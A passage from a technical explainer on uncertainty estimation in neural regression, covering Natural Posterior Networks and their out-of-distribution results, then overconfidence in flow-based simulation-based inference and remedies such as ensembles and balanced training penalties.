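1. A backbone turns x into a short feature vector.
2. A linear layer turns the features into a predicted distribution for y, such as a Gaussian.
3. A flow gives the density of the feature vector. Multiplying the density by a fixed constant gives the evidence n(x), which acts as a number of imaginary observations at x.
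4. The model averages its prediction with a vague prior, weighting each by its evidence.

For a Gaussian target, let χ contain the predicted averages of y and y². The last step is then

$$\chi_{\text{post}} = \frac{n_{\text{prior}}\,\chi_{\text{prior}} + n(x)\,\chi(x)}{n_{\text{prior}} + n(x)}$$

In the experiments, the targets were rescaled beforehand, and the prior for regression had evidence 1, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Suppose the network predicts a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. With evidence of 99, the averages give a mean of 1.98 and a standard deviation of 1.4. With evidence of 0.01, they give a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of almost 10, which is close to the prior.

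Training raises the evidence at familiar inputs. Because the density of the features must integrate to one, raising the density in one place lowers it elsewhere. A theorem in the paper shows that the evidence goes to zero as an input moves infinitely far away in almost any direction, if the backbone uses ReLU units, its linear pieces don't discard any feature, and the flow's density is reasonably smooth. Under these conditions the features also move infinitely far away, where a density that integrates to one must go to zero. The theorem doesn't cover inputs that are only moderately unusual.

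One experiment predicted hourly bicycle rentals and held out three seasons as unfamiliar data. The table gives a score out of 100 for how well the epistemic uncertainty identified each season, followed by the calibration error.

| Method | Winter | Spring | Autumn | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 15.3 | 13.7 | 15.1 | 6.05 |
| Ensemble | 42.5 | 21.3 | 22.0 | 5.88 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 55.0 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 1.95 |

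The Natural Posterior Network did best, and its predictions were nearly as accurate as the ensemble's, but none of the methods detected spring or autumn data well. When the unfamiliar data came from an unrelated table, the ensemble and the Natural Posterior Network both scored 100. The Natural Posterior Network therefore seems to detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as an ensemble, in about a fifth of the prediction time. It was less well calibrated on Concrete, with an error of 5.4 compared with 3.8 for the ensemble and 3.0 for dropout.

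The model gives y itself a simple distribution, so it cannot represent the two branches at x = 1. In principle, one could put a conditional flow for y on the same backbone and use the feature density only as a warning, with little extra computation.

The features also determine which changes the model can detect. The researchers give the example of a shape classifier whose features contain nothing about colour, so it would probably miss a change of colour. A regression model would likewise miss an unusual input if its backbone gave that input ordinary features. Evidence measures how common an input's features are, not how well the model predicts there, so a model can fit a common kind of input badly, as the Gaussian does at x = 1, and still assign it plenty of evidence.

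### Overconfidence in simulation-based inference

Scientists often use conditional flows to infer a simulator's parameters from data, such as the masses of two black holes that produced a gravitational wave. They draw parameters from a prior distribution, simulate data from each draw, and train a flow to predict the parameters from the data. This is regression with the parameters as the target, and the predicted distribution approximates the Bayesian posterior. It includes uncertainty from limited or noisy data, but not uncertainty from training the flow on a finite number of simulations.

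In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested whether the resulting regions have the right coverage. They used seven problems, including queues, epidemics, predator and prey populations and gravitational waves, with training budgets of 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. They trained five flows at each budget and measured their coverage on at least 5,000 new simulations. Every method they tested, including flows, was overconfident on at least one problem. The failures were most common with few simulations, but a large budget didn't always prevent them. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) repeats this warning.

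Hermans and colleagues argue that overconfidence is the worse error in science, because wrongly excluding a plausible value can misdirect research, whereas a region that is too large only fails to exclude some implausible values.

Averaging the densities of five flows trained on the same simulations consistently gave higher coverage than a typical single flow, and larger ensembles did better still, but some ensembles remained overconfident. Giving each member its own resample of the simulations didn't always help, possibly because each member then trains on fewer distinct examples.

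Averaging flows can raise coverage, but only if their errors differ. Suppose the correct posterior is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and each flow predicts the right width but misplaces the centre by a random error with standard deviation 0.7. A single flow's 90% intervals then contain only 82% of the true values. If the errors are independent, averaging many flows corrects the centre and widens the standard deviation to 1.22, so the 90% intervals contain about 96% of the true values. If every flow makes the same error, coverage stays at 82%. Flows trained on the same simulations share some of their error, so a real ensemble should fall between these cases.

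The members of an ensemble can share large errors. Badaracco and colleagues trained 512 unconditional flows on resamples of 100,000 data points and combined up to 128 of them in a weighted average. They tested whether new data were compatible with the average, allowing for uncertainty in the weights. On an artificial two-dimensional problem, the ensemble of 128 passed with test sets of up to 200,000 points. On four-dimensional data from particle jets, it failed at about 20,000 points, and allowing for uncertain weights made no difference. Changing the weights cannot correct an error that all the flows share, and such an error would not show up as disagreement between the members of an ordinary deep ensemble either.

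Another remedy is to add a penalty during training. In *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation*, Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to distinguish real pairs of parameters and data from shuffled ones. The classifier's output gives the ratio of the posterior to the prior. The penalty pushes its average outputs on real and shuffled pairs to sum to one. A perfect classifier meets this condition, and so does one that always answers 50%, which amounts to returning the prior. The penalty made the classifier less confident when simulations were few, and the resulting posteriors were wide enough for every problem and number of simulations they tested.

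*Balancing Simulation-based Inference for Conservative Posteriors* (Delaunoy, Miller and colleagues, 2023) extended the penalty to any method that provides a posterior density, including flows. The condition applies to flows because dividing a flow's density by the prior gives the same ratio. The balanced versions tended to be conservative on a wide range of problems, though not always. Unlike an ensemble, a balanced flow needs only one training run and one backbone pass, but it gives no separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Using the penalty in ordinary regression would require a substitute for the prior, such as an estimate of the overall distribution of y.
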